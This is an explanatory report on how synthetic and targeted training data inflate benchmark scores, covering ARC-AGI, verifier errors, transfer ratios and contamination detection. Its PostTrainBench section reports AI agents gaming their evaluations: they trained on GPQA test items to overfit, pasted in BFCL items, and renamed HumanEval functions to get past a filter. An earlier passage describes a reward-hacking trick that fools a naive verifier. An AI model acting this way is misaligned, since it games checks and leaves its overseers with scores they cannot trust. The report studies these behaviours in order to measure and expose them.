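Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, ran the solving, checking and training steps on puzzles of this kind. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, on 1,036 pieces of its own reasoning that ended in exactly the right grid. Its score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of that gain came from better use of a 12-hour limit on computing time, and the original model scored 42.36% without the limit. One small round of the loop therefore seems to have added little new ability.

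### Why the verifier matters most

No later step corrects a verifier's mistakes. Suppose a model solves a share p of the new tasks, and the verifier passes every correct answer along with a share f of the wrong ones. The share of wrong solutions in the training data is then

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a verifier passes every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves half the tasks, about 5% of the solutions that pass are wrong. That share rises to 49% if the model solves one task in 20, and to 83% if it solves one in 100. The verifier is therefore good enough for easy tasks but close to useless on hard ones, where the model has most to learn. Repeated rounds of generating solutions and training on those that pass can make this worse, because training on a trick that gets past the verifier makes the model use it more often.

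*Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* gives an example of such a trick. A model sees several plants labelled toxic or safe and has to write a rule that explains the labels. The intended rule is that plants with purple leaves are toxic. The model can instead list each plant's label (plant 1 is toxic, plant 2 is safe), and a naive verifier will accept the list because every label is correct. The leaderboard's makers catch this by renaming the plants and checking again, which breaks the list but not a real rule.

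Verifiers also reject correct work. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version, regardless of the quality of the fix. Such errors discard good solutions and can also skew what the model learns. For example, if a test accepts only one function name, every solution that passes uses that name.

Developers who generate puzzles can avoid many of these problems by writing the rule as a program first, then running it to get the answer. The answer key is then right even if no model can solve the puzzle. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on puzzles made this way, starting from Python programs that solve ARC training tasks and generating variations of them. Developers can't get a correct legal memo by running a program, so to generate legal tasks they have to rely on a rubric or another model's judgement, and errors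 in either carry over into training. This is a large part of why the method suits mathematics, code and puzzles better than most office work.

### Ambiguous, repetitive and badly pitched tasks

A puzzle with a correct answer key can still be unfair if its examples fit more than one rule. Suppose that in every example a red square moves three cells to the right and ends up at the edge of the grid. The rule could be "move three cells" or "move to the edge". If the test grid is wider, these rules give different answers, and the verifier accepts only one of them, even though a solver who picks the other has reasoned just as well.

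Nguyen and Trinh built a generator with unusually strict checks to reject puzzles that a wrong rule could also solve. Each puzzle has six pairs of grids. They accepted a puzzle only if up to eight of the rules most similar to the intended one, and every rule that differed from it in a single component, gave wrong results on at least two of the pairs. Twelve simple shortcut programs also had to fail, including one that copies the input and one that looks up colours in a table. About 71% of the rules they tried produced a puzzle that passed.

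Repetition is hard to spot because programs with different code can behave identically. Nguyen and Trinh started from 89,600 candidate programs, no two of which had the same code. When they ran the programs on a fixed set of grids, 5,705 behaved exactly like another program, and a further 29,423 did so after a rotation or reflection. So 39% of the candidates were duplicates, and a developer who compared only the code would have overestimated the variety. Language models asked for "more tasks like these" may well produce duplicates too, since they start from the same few samples.

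The difficulty of the puzzles has to suit the model, as with purchased tasks, and a generator makes it easy to replace puzzles that the model always or never solves. But training on the model's own correct solutions favors easy puzzles. In 100 attempts, an easy puzzle might yield 90 correct solutions and a hard one only one. Unless the developer limits the number of solutions per puzzle, the training data will come mostly from puzzles the model could already solve reliably.

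### How coverage can replace reasoning

Imagine a benchmark whose puzzles all combine a few of 50 simple rules, such as "mirror the grid", "fill in closed shapes" and "delete the smallest object". A developer generates a million practice puzzles by picking rules at random. How well these cover the test depends heavily on how many rules each puzzle combines:

| Rules per puzzle | Possible combinations | Average practice puzzles per combination | Combinations never practised |
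|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 816 | Practically none |
| 4 | 230,300 | About 4 | About 1% |
| 6 | 15.9 million | About 0.06 | About 94% |

Each row assumes that all million puzzles have the same number of rules. The third column is the average, a million divided by the second column. The last column assumes random sampling, in which case the share of combinations that never come up is about e^(−m), where m is the average.

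A test puzzle might require mirroring the grid and filling in closed shapes. Its grids are new, so a search of the training data would find no copy, but the model has trained on this combination about 800 times. The model only has to recognise which of 1,225 familiar types the puzzle belongs to, while a person seeing the benchmark for the first time has to work out the rules. If both answer correctly, they get the same score.

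With six rules, the model will usually face a combination it has never practised, and matching the two-rule coverage would take about 13 billion puzzles. Practice still helps somewhat, because each combination shares five of its six rules with 264 others, and the million puzzles include about 17 from those others on average. The shift from recognising a puzzle to reasoning about it is therefore gradual, with the model having to work out more and more for itself.

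### Synthetic tasks for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The foundation tried to make preparation useless. It made every puzzle different from the others and from anything on the web, so that a model couldn't memorise the answers. It gave only a few examples per puzzle, too few for ordinary statistical learning. It also based official scores on hidden puzzles. In the competition that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes, entries ran on 240 unseen puzzles without internet access, to prevent leaks.

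These measures work well against copying, which the generation loop doesn't do. Two unique puzzles can still use the same ideas, such as symmetry, counting and objects that block each other. The public puzzles are meant to teach solvers those ideas, which also makes them good samples for a generator. Hiding the test puzzles doesn't hide what kind of puzzles they are. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, accept that a model can overfit even a private test if the public and private puzzles are too similar and the model has trained on enough material from the domain. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles require more steps and take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. By the arithmetic above, that should make the space of puzzles harder to cover, though not impossible.

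*ARC-AGI-3* describes the loop as a simple way to produce the dense practice that the foundation believes leading models had on both benchmarks. Developers may plausibly have used such a loop, but there is little public evidence that they did. Gemini's use of ARC colour codes suggests that it was exposed to ARC data, but not that the data came from a generation loop, and no leading developer appears to have described running one to raise its ARC score. Chollet and colleagues also say that they can't measure how much the overfitting helped. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the best verified commercial model at the end of that year, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Some of that score may come from training data that covered similar tasks and some from better reasoning, and nobody has published a way to separate the two.

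By contrast, NVARC, the team of two NVIDIA researchers that won the foundation's 2025 competition, was open about its method. It scored 24.03% on the private puzzles. Its code repository lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented ones. Augmentation generally means making new versions of a puzzle by rotating it, swapping its colours or reordering its examples. The team trained a small model of about four billion parameters on these puzzles, then trained it again during the test on each puzzle's own examples.

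NVIDIA explains that large reasoning models could not run within the competition's time limit, so the team moved the complex reasoning "offline into a synthetic data pipeline". The final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". This account, from the people who built the system, closely matches the coverage example. The announcement also describes ARC puzzles as impossible to solve through scale or memorisation, which is hard to reconcile with that account, although the extra training on each puzzle did let the model adapt to something new. Taking the test this way cost about $0.20 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5.

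*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another system besides NVARC whose developers generated more than 2.3 million ARC-like puzzles, because the 1,120 public ones were too few to train a large model. Such training isn't limited to competition entries. *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1* is a published NVIDIA dataset for reinforcement learning in which a model must write a Python function that solves each ARC puzzle. Its "used_in" field contains the label "ultra_v3", which appears to refer to NVIDIA's general-purpose Nemotron 3 Ultra model. If so, NVIDIA has openly included ARC practice in a general model's training. That makes it more plausible that other developers have done the same without disclosing it, but it isn't evidence that any particular one has.

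Training on more puzzles doesn't always raise scores. Nguyen and Trinh further trained the model that NVARC released. Training on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score on hidden tasks from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better scheduling raised it to 33.06%. They also generated 95,993 puzzles that passed their checks, but no version trained on synthetic puzzles beat the one trained on real puzzles. One version trained on the real puzzles plus the whole synthetic set scored only 28.61%.

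The generated puzzles were valid and varied, but they may not have resembled the test closely enough. In ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, the output grid has the same shape as the input in 69.8% of pairs, compared with 10.2% in the generated set. The generated grids were also about twice as large. Alternatively, NVARC's original training may already have provided most of the benefit available from synthetic puzzles. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it is a good reason not to infer a score gain from the size of a synthetic dataset.

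### What AI agents do when told to raise a score

An AI agent can now run much of this process itself. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, the name of a benchmark, one powerful graphics processor, internet access and ten hours, but no training data or starter code. Their instructions were to achieve "maximum performance" on the benchmark, and they could run it as often as they liked to check their progress.

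Each agent faced 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks. The rules barred agents from training on the test's questions or answers, changing the evaluation program, or starting from any model other than the one provided. A separate AI judge read the code from each run, and if it found cheating, the run received the base model's score before training. The overall result is a weighted average in which harder benchmarks count for more. A point in competition mathematics counts three times as much as a point in function calling (writing correctly formatted commands to other software).

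The best agent in the March 2026 version used Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model tested | Overall | Function calling (BFCL) | School maths (GSM8K) | Science (GPQA) | Competition maths (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5% | 1.5% | 20.4% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Base model with worked examples in a plain prompt | 18.1% | 1.7% | 45.0% | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| Base model trained by the best agent | 23.2% | 75.9% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 5.0% |
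| Developers' own finished versions | 51.1% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 36.2% | 29.2% |

The agent tripled the overall score, but much of the gain probably came from the models learning to give usable answers. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so a base model that scores 8.5% must often be failing to give a usable answer. Worked examples in the prompt fix much of this without training, and they did about as well as the agent on both mathematics tests. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach roughly 30% overall just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

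Function calling is the exception, and the agents did very well at it. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's small Gemma model to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own finished version. The agent had only one test to prepare for, whereas Google was building a general assistant. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports a higher best overall result of 27.9%, still far below the developers' models.

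The agents mostly used supervised fine-tuning on existing datasets, so few ran the full loop. But some wrote their own data. For example, an agent using Opus 4.5 invented patients' questions about headaches, and suitable answers, to prepare for a medical benchmark.

### Copied items and data made to match

An audit of the newer agents' runs produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. In one case, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. In other runs, agents pasted test items into scripts meant to produce synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 labelled two of these items as exact BFCL samples. It also added `_custom` to the names of functions from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but left the logic and tests unchanged.

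Other agents used the benchmarks to guide the training data they generated, without copying anything directly. Opus 4.6 looked up the numbers of the BFCL items its model had failed and generated training data for those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files of HealthBench, the medical benchmark, to find its grading criteria and mix of themes, then wrote data to match. Rank and colleagues list both as contamination.

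The judge's written instructions are less clear about data written to fit a rubric. They allow an agent to view test questions and to train on similar datasets that don't overlap with the benchmark. They forbid training on any part of the test, including its questions with new answers, and they count a case as a violation if it is unclear whether the data overlaps. Judging by the cases in the paper, an agent may practise the same kind of task but may not work backwards from particular items or grading criteria.

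That distinction is sensible for a judge who can read all the code, but it is much harder for outsiders to apply. Florist problems look the same whether an agent wrote them because the benchmark covers arithmetic or because its model had just failed the baker problem. A company that orders new tasks from experts after every benchmark run is also using failures to choose its training data, though usually less precisely.

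No one had told the agents to cheat. Rank and colleagues note that Opus 4.6, the top scorer, also collected the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and suggest that more capable agents find more ways to break the rules. The evidence for a general trend is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. But the cases do show that a developer can end up with contaminated data without anyone at the company choosing to contaminate it, when an agent is told to maximise a score and has access to the test.

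### Rephrased test items

Synthetic data can also include leaked benchmark problems without anyone noticing, because the model that writes the practice problems may have seen the benchmark during its own training. When a developer asks it for new arithmetic problems, it might reword a benchmark problem about a baker into one about a bakery and a dozen rolls.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that models trained on reworded test items could match GPT-4, then among the strongest models available. The items came from three widely used benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. Filters that look for shared runs of words missed reworded items, and they also flagged unrelated multiple-choice questions whose answer options happened to match. A better filter found previously unknown contamination in popular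 training sets.

Later work suggests that the problem has persisted. Spiesberger and colleagues found it in real training data, in the form of semantic duplicates. No single filter removed more than a few of them. *PostTrainBench* describes an agent that trained on a public collection of coding exercises containing problems derived from HumanEval. Another agent tried to avoid leakage with a filter that searched for the names of more than 70 HumanEval functions, but the `_custom` suffix that a different agent used would have defeated such a filter.

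Grid puzzles allow a stricter check for copies, because the usual ways of altering a puzzle are known in advance. Before releasing their 12,000 rules, Nguyen and Trinh compared the puzzles with 19,721 existing ones, ignoring rotations, reflections and changes of colour, and found no matches. But a developer can't run this check against private test items, so it won't recognise a near copy that its generator happens to produce, and the benchmark's owner usually can't see the training data.

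## How far targeted data raises scores, and whether the gains carry over

Developers rarely disclose what they trained on, but for a few experiments both the added tasks and the scores before and after training are public. In those experiments, targeted data raised the score on the matching test by 11 to 18 percentage points. Scores on other tests usually rose too, though mostly by less. Mercor and Surge AI ran most of the experiments and did most of the testing. Both sell training tasks, so they had a commercial interest in good results.

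### Gains on the matching test

Mercor's run with 874 tasks was the first of a series. *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (Mercor, 2026) describes a larger run with 1,928 tasks of the same kind, again from worlds that don't appear in APEX-Agents.

Surge AI created GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about professional documents. Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf* gives manuals, wiring diagrams and blueprints as examples. Surge AI trained an open model on 1,465 tasks of this kind in two stages. The first was self-distillation, in which the model learned from its own outputs with the help of feedback based on rubrics. The second was reinforcement learning with the rubrics as the reward.

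CoreCraft, also from Surge, simulates customer support at an online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) split its tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. A related Surge experiment used only 363 training tasks, which involved long office work with spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers. The model rarely solved these tasks unaided, so *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model and then used reinforcement learning.

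*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) uses machine-generated data. Its 1,781 tasks require a model to combine several calls to Korean public data services.

| Training tasks | Model | Method | Matching test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,928 from Mercor | Qwen3.5-397B | Reinforcement learning | APEX-Agents | 16.11% | 27.29% |
| 1,465 from Surge | Kimi K2.7 | Self-distillation, then reinforcement learning | GDP.pdf | 11.0% | 24.5% |
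| 1,000 from CoreCraft | GLM 4.6 | Reinforcement learning | 150 withheld CoreCraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| 363 office tasks from Surge | Qwen3.5-122B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 40 withheld office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| 1,781 generated tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | Reinforcement learning | The same researchers' benchmark | 17.6% | 30.9% |

These gains are large for so little data. The GDP.pdf result, for instance, is within nine points of the 33.4% that the best model scores in *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis' own version of the test.

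CoreCraft's scoring rule helps explain the size of the gain, because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every criterion in the rubric. Suppose each task has 20 criteria and the model meets each one 93% of the time, independently of the others. It will pass about 23% of tasks, but if it improves to 95% per criterion, it will pass about 36%. A model that becomes slightly more reliable can therefore gain more than ten points without learning to do anything new.

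Fixing the test harness can raise a score as much as training on targeted data. Before training, Mercor fixed faults in its harness, such as missing software packages and a slideshow tool that returned nothing even when it worked. These fixes raised a smaller Qwen model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training on the tasks. Mercor estimates that one pass through the training tasks would have raised the reward about as much on the unfixed harness. Comparing a "before" score from the faulty harness with an "after" score from the repaired one would therefore credit the data with about six points that came from the repairs.

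The withheld tasks also closely resemble the training tasks. CoreCraft's 150 test tasks use the same shop, tools and kind of rubric as the other 1,000, so a model can do better on them by learning customer support in general or by learning where this shop keeps its warranty records. In the office experiment, Mehta and colleagues use their withheld tasks only to check that training worked, and say that such tasks cannot establish transfer, which requires a test built by someone else.

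### The transfer ratio

One way to express how far a gain carries over is the transfer ratio, the gain on an independent test divided by the gain on the targeted one:

T = (b₁ − b₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

Here, a is the score on the targeted test, b is the score on the independent test, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after training. A ratio of 1 means the model gained as many points on the independent test as on the targeted one. A ratio of 0 means none of the gain carried over, and a negative ratio means training made the model worse at the independent test.

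CoreCraft gives the clearest example. Its model gained 11.39 points on the targeted test. Mehta and colleagues also tested it on two kinds of function calling (BFCL), retail customer service (τ²-Bench) and long tasks with many tools (Toolathlon).

| Independent test | Before | After | Gain in points | Transfer ratio | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.40 | 50% |
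| BFCL Simple | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 | 0.18 | 24% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 | 0.60 | 8% |

The abstract includes only the three larger gains, which have ratios of about 0.4 to 0.65. Adding BFCL Simple lowers the bottom of the range to 0.18.

These ratios need care because, as the last column shows, a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another. The model gained half of the nine points at most available on BFCL Parallel, but fewer than seven of the 81 available on Toolathlon. Ranked by the share of failures removed, BFCL Parallel moves from third place to first and Toolathlon from second to last. Training removed about 15% of failures on the targeted test, so by this measure three of the four outside tests improved more than the targeted one did. Neither measure is the correct one. The ratio is useful mainly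 for showing whether gains carried over at all, and much less for comparing 0.4 with 0.6.

Small tests make the ratio even less certain. If the model tried each of the 150 CoreCraft tasks once before training and once after, and the attempts were independent, the gain of 11.4 points would have a standard error of about five points. A true gain of six points would raise Toolathlon's ratio to 1.1, and a true gain of 17 would lower it to 0.4. The real error is probably somewhat smaller because the tasks were the same both times.

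The model trained on 363 office tasks gained 17.5 points on its 40 withheld tasks. It also gained 9.6 points on Toolathlon, 5.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, 5.3 on τ²-Bench, 3.5 on BFCL and 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of difficult command-line work. These gains were 0.16 to 0.55 times the gain on the withheld tasks. The largest of them, on Toolathlon, is unsurprising because that benchmark had inspired the training tasks, which reused some of its tools. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is more interesting because none of the training tasks involved software engineering.

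The GDP.pdf run raised the model's score on OpenAI's GDPval almost as much as on GDP.pdf, a ratio close to 1. The share of GDPval tasks on which the model earned at least 90% of the rubric points rose from 19.5% to 32.7%, a gain of 13.2 percentage points, compared with 13.5 on GDP.pdf. Surge AI also reports that the model improved in sectors absent from training. But GDP.pdf counts only complete passes, while the GDPval figure allows a model to miss a tenth of the points, so a different threshold could give a noticeably different ratio.

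Mercor's results also show partial transfer. Its trained models kept most of their gains when it replaced the harness with a very different one, and they improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the academic questions of HLE and GPQA, every change was within the margin of error. An earlier model, which Mercor (2026) trained on APEX-style tasks, improved on Toolathlon and GDPval, and even on medical questions that its training tasks did not cover. Training on long tasks seems to help with other long tasks, but there is little sign that it helps with difficult exam questions.

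### The 1,700 coding tasks

Surge's coding experiment has the broadest set of outside tests. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code by reinforcement learning alone on 1,000 SWE-bench-style tasks and 700 Terminal-Bench-style tasks, all written by experts. The reward was the share of hidden checks passed, so passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25. On the SWE-bench-style tasks, breaking any existing feature reduced the reward to zero.

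| Test | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 |
| DeepSWE (new features in existing software) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (building whole systems) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |

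This run has no transfer ratio because the paper gives no score on withheld tasks from the training collection. But the run has stronger safeguards than the other experiments. Surge collected the training tasks before four of the six tests came out, found no overlap with any of them, and reports every benchmark it tried. The improvement pooled across the tests is very unlikely to be due to chance, with Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 counted once because they share most of their tasks.

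The individual results are less certain. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon comes from solving four more tasks, and the 7.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4 from solving five more. For DeepSWE, the "before" score of 31.0% comes from the public leaderboard. Surge's own run of the same model before training, with the same harness, scored 26.5%, which would make the gain 16.9 points instead of 12.4. Because these two scores for the same model differ by 4.5 points, gains of less than about five points on a test of this size mean little.

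Scores rose least on SWE-Bench Pro, the test closest to the training format, perhaps partly because of the broken tasks that OpenAI found in it. The 363 office tasks had produced a larger gain on it (5.8 points) than 1,000 tasks in its own format plus 700 others. But the two models started from very different scores, and the coding model's failures fell by 12%, compared with 7% for the office-trained model, which rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

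According to Mehta and colleagues, the model carried over a way of finishing work. The untrained model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task, it met nearly all of the 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. It passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the task. The trained model put the functions where the specification asked and passed all 137. In the office experiment, the share of SWE-Bench Pro attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. Checking one's work is useful in almost any task, so this habit could plausibly explain transfer between such different tasks. But the researchers chose most of their coding examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, so these examples can't show how often the habit decided the outcome.

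None of the Surge or Mercor experiments compares training on tasks that resemble the test with training on the same amount of other data. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of a gain comes from the resemblance and how much from well-made training data of any kind. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a second paper on the office run, acknowledges that controlled comparisons are needed to establish the cause.

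Publication is also selective, because a seller has little reason to write up a dataset that failed. Surge AI's blog has about half a dozen posts on training runs with its data, and all of them report gains. The coding paper says that Surge did not select its tasks to improve a benchmark score, but the blog post about the same run is called "Hill-Climbing a SWE Agent", and "hill-climbing" usually means making repeated changes to raise a score.

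### Training that didn't carry over

Researchers who don't sell training tasks have found much less transfer. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Vera and colleagues (2026) built three kinds of task from the code of Django, which supplies almost half the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In these tasks, a model writes a function from its description, completes a half-written function, or repairs a broken one.

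JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026) describes two experiments with these tasks. The first compared publicly available models that others had trained for SWE-bench with the models they started from. The trained models scored much higher on SWE-bench. On the three Django tasks and on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming-contest problems, scores fell more often than they rose, and no model improved on all four. If SWE-bench training had taught these models to work with Django in general, their scores on the Django tasks should have risen too.

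In the second experiment, the team controlled the training data by fine-tuning code models on one kind of Django task at a time. The three kinds together had 3,180 training examples and 359 test examples. Every model improved on the kind it was trained on, but transfer to the other two kinds and to LiveCodeBench was weak or negative, even though the Django tasks all came from the same codebase. This resembles the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found with semantic duplicates.

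The training method may explain part of the difference from Surge's results. The JetBrains team used supervised fine-tuning, and most of the public models had learned from recorded solutions to SWE-bench-style tasks. DeepSWE-Preview, the one public model that improved on more tests than it declined on, used reinforcement learning alone. Imitation teaches a model to produce answers in a particular form, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any answer that completes the task. However, a single model is weak evidence for this explanation. In the Korean study, reinforcement learning raised a model's score by 13.4 points, while supervised fine-tuning of the same model on identical tasks raised it by 9.7. But that comparison used the benchmark that matched the training tasks, so it doesn't show which method's gains carry over better to other tests.

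The variety of the training data may also explain why the results differed. The JetBrains models were trained on one kind of exercise in one codebase, while Surge's training tasks covered many projects and types of work. The tests also required different ways of working. A model trained to search through files, run code and revise its work over many steps may do badly when it has to write a function in one go, even if it has not become worse at programming.

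The names of tests don't show how much the tests differ. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, measured where the changes in five coding benchmarks fall within a project, how much code they add or remove, and how central the affected code is. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differ on all three measures, even though both consist mainly of bug fixes and SWE-Gym's makers built it to train models for this sort of work. A low transfer ratio between two "bug-fixing" tests might therefore mean that the model learned something narrow, or that the tests have less in common than their labels suggest. Shayanfar and colleagues say that their measurements don't establish why transfer fails.

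The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports an even starker failure to carry over. A hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one of the benchmark's games, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. This is only an analogy for training data, because people put their knowledge into the surrounding software and the model itself learned nothing. But it shows that preparation can account for almost all of the score on one task and add nothing on another that looks to an outsider like the same kind of puzzle.

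### What Chatbot Arena data is worth

A leaderboard can be a source of lookalike data. Chatbot Arena, LMArena's main leaderboard, ranks models by visitors' votes, as WebDev Arena does, but visitors can make any request. Developers whose models take part receive some of these requests, which are a sample of what future voters will ask.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested how much training on Arena data raises scores. They fine-tuned versions of a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, then measured them on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70%. That is a gain of about 26 percentage points, or 112% in relative terms, as the paper reports it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve.

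LMArena objected that the experiment had not measured Chatbot Arena at all. It had used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests for which a language model picks the winners instead of human voters. The objection is sound regarding the size of the effect, because 26 points on ArenaHard can't be converted into places on the leaderboard, and a model could please an automated judge in ways that wouldn't impress human voters. But it doesn't refute the main finding, that training on Arena requests helps a model answer more requests of the same kind. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

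The MMLU result is weak evidence about transfer, because practice at answering visitors' requests is unlikely to teach a model more about subjects such as chemistry. A better comparison would have used conversations from another source, where a model that had really become more helpful should also have won more often.

### When preparation is legitimate

Training toward a test is easy to justify when the test is a fair sample of the work. If a shop wants a model to handle returns and warranty claims, and a benchmark consists of realistic ones, a model that trains on a thousand more of them gets better at the job. CoreCraft's eleven-point gain would be real progress to such a shop, much as altitude training was for the runners in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison. On this view, the way to fix a narrow benchmark is to make it more representative.

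But most readers don't run that shop, and targeted training makes the score a worse guide to their own work. Microsoft (2026) calls optimising for an influential benchmark rational but says that it makes the benchmark "less representative of general capability". It also says that a score carries no information about a use that the benchmark didn't test. That seems too strong, because gains on one test often came with gains on others in the experiments above.

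A transfer ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that targeted training has made a benchmark less predictive, because even general improvement raises some scores more than others. Suppose that, among models nobody has prepared for a benchmark, those that score ten points higher on it tend to score eight points higher on a hospital's own tasks. The ratio to compare against is then 0.8. If targeted training raises a model's benchmark score by ten points and its hospital score by eight, the benchmark predicts as well as it did before. If the hospital score rises by only four, anyone relying on the benchmark will overestimate the model's hospital score by four points and may pick it over a better model.

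CoreCraft is a real example of this. After training, GLM 4.6 passed 36.76% of the withheld tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 33.49% and almost level with GPT-5.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, passed only 7.21%. On Toolathlon, the trained model landed between Grok-4 and Haiku, so a buyer who relied on CoreCraft would have overestimated it relative to Haiku. Some of this mismatch existed before training, when GLM 4.6 already led Haiku by 18 points on CoreCraft, but training widened that lead to almost 30 points.

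Those who defend preparation therefore need to show that gains on outside tests are as large as the higher benchmark score would lead people to expect, on tasks that someone else wrote after the training data was complete. The coding paper comes closest on the timing and choice of tests, although Surge itself ran the trained model. Critics need to show that prepared models do worse on unfamiliar work than unprepared models with the same benchmark score, because smaller gains on outside tests don't prove their case. The JetBrains results suggest this for narrow training, but they compare models before and after training, not models with equal scores.

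Testing either claim properly would take many more tasks than these experiments used. Toolathlon has 108 tasks, and SWE-Marathon has 20. For a model that gained 11 points on the targeted benchmark, ratios of 0.4 and 0.8 imply gains of about 4.5 and 9 points elsewhere. Researchers would need roughly 1,700 tasks to tell these gains apart reliably, assuming the model attempts each task once and passes about a quarter of them. They would need somewhat fewer if they compared results on each task before and after training. Writing 1,700 tasks would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million at the market prices reported earlier.

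## Finding out from outside whether a model was prepared for a test

Leading developers keep their training data secret, so an outsider who suspects a model was prepared for a test can usually study only the finished model. With the available methods, the outsider looks for side effects of training on the test or on something like it. Leakage produces more of these side effects than lookalike data does.

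| Method | What the outsider measures | Likely result after leakage | Likely result after training on lookalike data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Whether the model writes out test items nobody showed it | It may recite them | No match |
| Confidence | Whether the model gives test items higher probabilities than similar unseen text | A gap, at least at first | Little or no gap |
| Changed or newly written items | Whether the score drops | A drop | Perhaps no drop |
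| Traces in reasoning | Whether the model uses details missing from the prompt | Hidden rules or answers | Habits and conventions of the format |
| Equal practice | How models rank after the same extra training | The advantage may remain | The advantage should shrink |

### Getting a model to recite the test

Searching the training data for the test items is the most direct check, but only people with access to the data can do that. An outsider can instead have the model write freely and compare its output with the test. If the model writes out the baker problem word for word when the problem isn't in the prompt, it was almost certainly trained on that problem.

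Some earlier checks gave a model the first half of a question to see whether it could finish it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* points out that success could have other explanations, because the model already has part of the item. Its own test, from November 2026, gives the model no part of the items being sought. The researchers tested four openly available base models on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples followed by one test question, and switched off the signals that normally end an answer. A base model then continues in the same format, writing more questions and answers until it reaches a length limit. A program searched this extra text for other items from the same benchmark.

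A match required the whole question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the correct answer to appear together, with only differences in capitals and spacing allowed. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program did not count.

| Share of test items recited | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) |
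|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

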